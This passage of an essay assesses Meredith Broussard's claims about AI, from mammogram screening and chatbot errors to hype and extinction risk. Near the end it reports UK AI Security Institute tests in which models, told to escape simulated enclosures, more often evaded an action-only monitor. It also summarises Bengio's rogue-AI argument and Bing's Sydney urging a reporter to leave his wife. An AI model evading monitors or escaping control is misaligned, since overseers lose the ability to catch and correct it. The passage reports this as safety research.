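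She also described a study in which a model was accurate at the hospital that trained it but performed badly at another. That is a real danger, but not an inevitable one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports scores between 0.921 and 0.928 on the ranking measure described above for three commercial programs on Norwegian mammograms. A program that researchers trained on Norwegian mammograms scored 0.925, so training on local images gave it no visible advantage.

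### Who benefits?

The trial doesn't answer Broussard's main question about medical AI, which is whether it works equally well for everyone. Gommers and colleagues found that the improvement held across ages and breast densities, but they don't list race among their comparisons. Broussard points out that training images often come from a single hospital system, whose patients may not be very diverse because American neighborhoods are segregated.

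In *Bias between the zeroes and ones*, a reprint of the Guardian interview, Corbyn asked whether medical algorithms should have to meet "acceptable thresholds" for bias. Broussard said the world wasn't ready for that conversation. She would fix some of the racism in medicine, such as the assumption behind the kidney formula, before anyone embeds it in code.

A breast doctor at George Washington University takes nearly the opposite view in Columbia Magazine's *How AI Helps Doctors Spot Tumors*. Her practice uses AI on every mammogram, and she says it finds more cancers and finds them earlier. She argues that general radiologists read most mammograms in underserved communities and do worse than specialists, so AI could help patients there.

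If she is right, waiting could leave some cancers undetected. A program might find ten extra cancers among 10,000 White women and five among 10,000 Black women, which would help both groups but widen the gap between them. Broussard doesn't say in her answer whether a hospital should switch off such a program.

### Replacing doctors

Broussard told The Markup that AI wasn't good enough to replace doctors and that radiologists wouldn't lose their jobs to it anytime soon, though "maybe, possibly, someday." Her view is consistent with the MASAI trial, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. But the AI replaced the second reader in most cases. A hospital can need fewer radiologists without replacing all of them, a possibility her interviews don't really address.

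So far, breast screening has had too few radiologists. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that shortages make it difficult for several countries to keep having two people read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, also describes a shortage and predicts that the workload will grow as guidelines extend screening to more age groups. These shortages fit Broussard's prediction, although they would also give hospitals a strong reason to let AI do more of the reading.

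How well AI would do alone is a separate question. In the Norwegian study, the newest version of the program gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent for an older version. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 percent of the cancers found between screenings. Some of those cancers may be impossible for anyone to see on the earlier scan. For *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the original scans from 46 such cases and saw no sign of cancer on 19. The AI marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11.

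Broussard also learned from her project that American hospitals get paid when a radiologist reads a scan but not when an AI does. This gives them a reason to keep radiologists, while insurers, who pay for the readings, have a reason to prefer AI. Some clinics can keep the radiologist and still earn money from AI by charging patients for it as an extra. AARP's *How AI Is Making Mammograms More Accurate* describes a California woman who paid $40 for an extra AI review in August 2024 and turned out to have early cancer in her milk ducts. Broussard had heard of the $40 charge and said she wouldn't pay it, though she had no objection if it eased someone's anxiety.

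Broussard's strongest objection to replacing doctors with AI is personal. She told ABC News that she wants to hear bad medical news from a doctor, not a machine. Many patients would agree, but reading a scan and breaking the news are different jobs. Jamie DePolo, who hosted the Breastcancer.org episode, said she doesn't get to speak to the radiologist when she has a mammogram. An AI could read the scan, and the same doctor as before could still talk to the patient.

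Corbyn also asked about Sam Altman, the OpenAI co-founder, who had promoted AI doctors as a solution to the healthcare crisis. Corbyn thought Altman was suggesting human doctors for the wealthy and AI for everyone else. Broussard said that AI in medicine "doesn't work particularly well," so it was a problem if a very wealthy person kept human doctors and offered AI to others. She added that the algorithms would affect everybody anyway, so people might as well address the problems.

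That reply is a good one to someone who wants to take doctors away, but it is weaker where people have no doctor, because the alternative is no care at all. Many patients have since found a use for AI that fits neither of Altman's supposed tiers. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Burt Rosen, a 60-year-old with two kinds of cancer, who uses AI to help manage his symptoms and treatment while still under doctors' care.

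## What did she say about ChatGPT, AI hype and existential risk?

Jonathan Van Ness opened his March 2023 interview with Broussard by reading an introduction that ChatGPT had written in his style. The chatbot had given her book the wrong subtitle. According to Earwolf's transcript, Broussard told him that ChatGPT was "really impressive" and good for mundane jobs such as summarizing. She mentioned a boy at a Catholic school who used it for his homework, to summarize Bible passages he couldn't understand.

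By June she sounded less sure what large language models were for. She told The Markup that they were "an impressive scientific achievement" and fun for the first 20 minutes. She was willing to believe they were useful for something, but she didn't know what yet. She thought everybody should learn about them and use them, and nobody should be scared of them.

Broussard's descriptions of how chatbots work have held up much better than her predictions about how much they will matter.

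### False answers and old knowledge

Broussard warned Marketplace's listeners that nothing a chatbot produces is "guaranteed to be true." A false sentence can resemble the training data just as closely as a true one. When ChatGPT made up the subtitle *How to Fix the Hidden Failures of AI* for her book, she called it not bad as a guess.

The strongest models still make things up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and guesses on 59 percent of the other 30 gives about 18 false answers, so the rate is not the share of all its answers that are false. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, put the rate for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4 percent, so the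 problem varies a lot between models.

She also told The Markup that language models are "frozen in time." Developers have to stop collecting training data at some point, and she believed the cutoff for the free version of ChatGPT was September 2021. She didn't think this mattered much for building a birdhouse, but she said attitudes to race, gender and disability had changed since then.

The Markup's editors added a note to her answer saying that a paid version of ChatGPT would get current information from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In a chatbot with search, the model writes a query, a separate program fetches web pages, and the model uses their text to answer. Searching doesn't change the numbers inside the model, which were fixed when training ended. So Broussard was right about the model, but people would soon be using it in a product that could look things up.

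Search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots in which 14 percent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Search also can't find what nobody has posted, and Broussard was worried about people who had been driven off the internet by bullies.

She was less accurate about the training data. At her lecture for the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, she discussed C4, a large collection of web text that the Washington Post had just investigated. She said that calling such data "clean" only means it is tidy, and that people wrongly imagine somebody has taken out the curse words. But Google did remove every page containing a word from a list of obscenities when it built C4, though hate sites still got through. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et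 al., 2021) found that the filter had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, which is a better example for her argument than the one she gave.

### "Not the reinvention of fire"

In Cambridge, Gina Neff asked Broussard for one thing she wished people understood amid the hype. Broussard said that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, was "not the reinvention of fire" and would change "a couple of things a little bit." She called ChatGPT a souped-up version of the autocomplete in Gmail. People had expected autocomplete to transform writing too, she said, and it hadn't.

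She had already given Van Ness a reason to doubt that comparison. She told him that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and that the technology behind ChatGPT had 176 billion. She added that predictions become more precise as developers put in more data. If size and data make that much difference, we can't infer much about a far larger system from the modest effects of Gmail's autocomplete.

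The prediction has turned out badly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, AI wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions that month, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In November, an AI research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

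Programming and mathematics have changed a great deal, but a change on that scale is harder to see in the whole economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that American workers produced 2.1 percent more per hour than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years. "A couple of things a little bit" was wrong, though someone could still argue that AI hasn't met the high standard of fire.

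### What "just math" leaves open

Broussard uses the phrase "AI is just math" in two different arguments. In one, she told MIT Technology Review that AI is just math and that she doesn't think math should govern everything in the world. This argument is about which decisions people should give to computers, and she could hold that view no matter how capable computers became.

In Cambridge she used the phrase to reassure people. She said AI is only math, so there is no Terminator, no R2-D2 (she was a little sad about that one) and no robot takeover. This argument doesn't work, because knowing what a system is made of doesn't tell you what it can do. Chess programs, for example, are also just math, and they can beat the best human players.

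Calling a chatbot autocomplete has the same weakness. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, asks people to imagine a detective novel that ends with the detective naming the culprit. A program that could reliably predict that name would have to use the clues well. Predicting the next word can therefore be trivial or very demanding, depending on the text, and researchers have to test a model to find out how well it does it.

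The comparison leaves out other ways that developers train models. They have a model attempt math or programming problems many times, check the results automatically, and adjust its numbers to make successful attempts more likely. The model then learns to get the right answer as well as to resemble existing text.

Broussard told the Prindle Institute's podcast that a model is "a very sophisticated pattern recognition and reproduction machine." If "reproduction" means copying, some recent results don't fit that description. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, settling a decades-old question. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI." The model couldn't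 have copied the solution from its training data, because nobody had found one. Broussard could reply that the model had combined older patterns in a new way. That may be true, but it is also true of much human mathematics.

Broussard observed that a mathematical system can surprise the people who build it. She told Van Ness about Sydney, the chatbot inside Bing, which had asked a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Sydney's answers became weirder the longer a conversation ran, which she said nobody had expected. Microsoft responded by limiting how long people could talk to it.

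Broussard dislikes the term "black box." She told MIT Technology Review that it is a convenient way to avoid a long conversation about math, and that reporters should stop using it as an excuse. When she writes about a complex system, she tries to separate what nobody knows from what she personally doesn't know. On the Prindle Institute's podcast, she compared herself to a mechanic who can look at an unfamiliar car and have a fair idea of what's happening under the hood.

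That works for the general method of building a language model, but much less well for explaining a particular answer, which is computed from billions of numbers that no programmer chose. Even researchers don't understand some of this. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that his team is turning to safety work with quicker results. Reporters can still follow Broussard's advice. They can ask whether anybody has tested a system for bias and compare its inputs and outputs themselves, without knowing how it reaches its answers.

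### Magic and the movies

Broussard blames much of the hype on films. She told Undark that people see the surveillance in *Minority Report* as a future they want to bring about. She also objected to the more cheerful fantasy that computers will take care of everything mundane and people will never have to talk to each other. In The Good Robot's *Why Sexism, Racism and Ableism in Tech are 'More than a Glitch'*, she traced her own mistaken expectations of the mammogram program to Hollywood.

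She also blames the people who sell technology. In Cambridge she again mentioned the professor who had told her to pretend a programming idea was magic. She said students who learn this way go on to big technology companies and tell their colleagues to trust them and not ask too many questions. She told The Markup that making technology seem mysterious and powerful is a way to keep people out and persuade them to spend more money. It also makes people less likely to object when a computer treats them unfairly.

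Her remedy is to teach people how these systems work, an understanding she calls computational literacy. Part of it is noticing how ordinary AI is. She told The Markup that people were already using it in search engines, automatic transcripts and the Snapchat filter that gives them cat ears.

Some research broadly supports Broussard. Tully, Longoni and Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. They were also more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require a human. This doesn't establish that lessons in AI would make anyone better at challenging an unfair decision.

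This kind of literacy can also mislead people if it is mostly reassurance. Broussard told The Good Robot that she had been hearing the same promises about technology for decades, and hearing so many false ones is a good reason to doubt the next. But someone who doubts every promise can't tell when one is true. A person who learned in 2023 that ChatGPT was just autocomplete would have been poorly prepared for 2026.

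### Was extinction worth worrying about?

Broussard told her Cambridge audience on 9 May 2023 that there was no existential risk "that we need to be worried about right now." She urged them to deal with the damage AI was already doing "instead of obsessing over imaginary problems in an imaginary future."

Three weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent machine learning researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

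When Lam Thuy Vo of The Markup brought up the statement in June, she asked what Broussard made of "this hype around AI" and the conversation it produces. Her question treated the warning as hype. Broussard answered that it was important to focus on the harms people experience every day, and listed Rotterdam's welfare model, biased predictions of reoffending, and soap dispensers, smartwatches and selfie sticks that work badly for people with darker skin. These could all be serious problems whether or not AI might one day kill everyone. Vo moved on to "doomerism" and asked how to stop the harm AI was already doing, and neither of them discussed why the signatories were worried.

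Bengio had set out his reasons that May in an essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. He starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible. A computer that could learn as well as a person would probably surpass us, because it would also have greater speed and memory and could share what it learns with copies of itself. If someone gave such a system goals that didn't fully include human welfare, or it acquired them by accident, it might pursue them at our expense, and people might be unable to stop it.

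Each step in Bengio's argument is open to dispute. Machines might need something that present methods can't provide, or engineers might find reliable ways to control their goals. But pointing out that AI is just math doesn't answer him, because he assumes that a brain is a machine too. His argument also doesn't depend on a Terminator or a conscious computer. Other warnings don't depend on a computer having goals of its own, since a person could use a capable program to help design a biological weapon.

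Broussard's 2018 book relied on a different objection, that computer scientists "gave up on general AI in the 1990s," a line she quotes in her doctoral commentary. Many researchers did give up, but by the time the book came out, DeepMind and OpenAI had both started and were openly trying to build general AI.

Her Cambridge statement makes a factual claim and a claim about what people should worry about. The factual claim, that AI couldn't wipe out humanity in May 2023, was almost certainly right. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and backed by over 30 countries and international organizations, found that current systems still lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. It added that they were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own for longer, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely a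 loss of control was.

People could still have had good reason to worry in 2023. If a danger is ten years away and the precautions take ten years to develop, people have to start on them now. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since reported progress in some of the abilities that concern Bengio. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute also found that two OpenAI models could break into its hardest simulated company network without human help, although the network had no active defenders and the models' safeguards were off. These findings don't make extinction likely, but they do make the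 problem much less imaginary than it was in Cambridge.

### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Many critics of the technology industry share Broussard's priorities. The Nation lists a January 2024 episode of Tech Won't Save Us with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, titled "AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems." Gebru co-wrote the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, which Broussard urged The Markup's readers to look up. The paper warned that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb the prejudices of the web and produce fluent text that people mistake for understanding.

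Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about such problems. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Participants then said how much various risks concerned them.

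The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were already much more worried about the immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which worrying more about one risk means worrying less about another. The experiments don't cover how newspapers assign a limited number of reporters or how foundations award a limited number of grants. Attention to extinction could still draw those resources away from work on bias.

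Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued when the statement came out that societies can manage several risks at once. He named systemic bias among the other urgent risks and said it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. New York's laws offer some support for his argument. New York City already requires bias audits of hiring software. From January 2027, a state law will also require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

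Broussard might still think, reasonably, that present harms deserve most of the money because they are certain and have real victims. But to defend that position against the signatories, she would need a view on how likely a catastrophe is and whether early work could prevent one, and she didn't give The Markup her view on either question.

### Did she change her mind?

Broussard kept giving interviews as the models improved. In New Scientist's *Meredith Broussard on trusting artificial intelligence* (2024), released that April, she explained why there is no such thing as trustworthy AI, according to its description. She also returned to Andrew Keen's show in 2024, about sixteen months after her first visit. According to Keen's summary, she noted that AI is "dramatically disrupting the world" while it continues to spread stupidity and compound inequality. If that is a fair paraphrase, she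 had moved a long way from her earlier prediction of "a couple of things a little bit." But the words are Keen's, and he doesn't mention challenging her on that prediction.

Other hosts were unlikely to press her on extinction. In *How 'Technochauvinism' Leads to Bad AI*, Damiani introduced her by saying that the "hype-doom binary" is rarely helpful, which is close to her own position. The Good Robot's hosts asked her a hard question about where to draw the line between low-risk and high-risk facial recognition, but didn't ask about ChatGPT or existential risk.

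Her doctoral commentary contains her most detailed test of generative AI. In October 2024 she uploaded *Artificial Unintelligence* to Google's NotebookLM, a program that answers questions about documents, and asked it to summarize each chapter. Some of the results were close to adequate. But her passage about kindergarteners counting the pockets in their classroom was summarized as being about kindergarteners collecting pocket money. Most of the summaries had footnotes, but they linked to unrelated parts of the book.

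Broussard thought the program had written "money" because it is the most likely word to follow "pocket," and used Google search trends to show that "pocket money" is the more common phrase. That may well be the cause, but a language model also takes the surrounding text into account, which is how it can write about pockets without mentioning money. She also complained that the summaries were repetitive and took up ten pages, though she hadn't asked for shorter ones. The one improvement she found was that the program called her "they," whereas earlier programs had usually assumed she was a man.

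She concluded that generative AI was "nifty" but had a long way to go before it produced anything better than mediocre prose. Her test of one program's summaries was fair, since she knew the book better than anyone, but she didn't test programming or mathematics, where the models were about to improve most.

Her view of existential risk hadn't changed either. One of the summaries described a future in which technology enhances our lives "rather than threatens" them, and Broussard objected to the word "threatens." She wrote that she usually goes out of her way to explain that AI is "not an existential threat, merely another technology." The topics of her April 2026 appearance on the Tech Humanist Show included Hollywood's influence, false answers from chatbots and the environmental impact of data centers.
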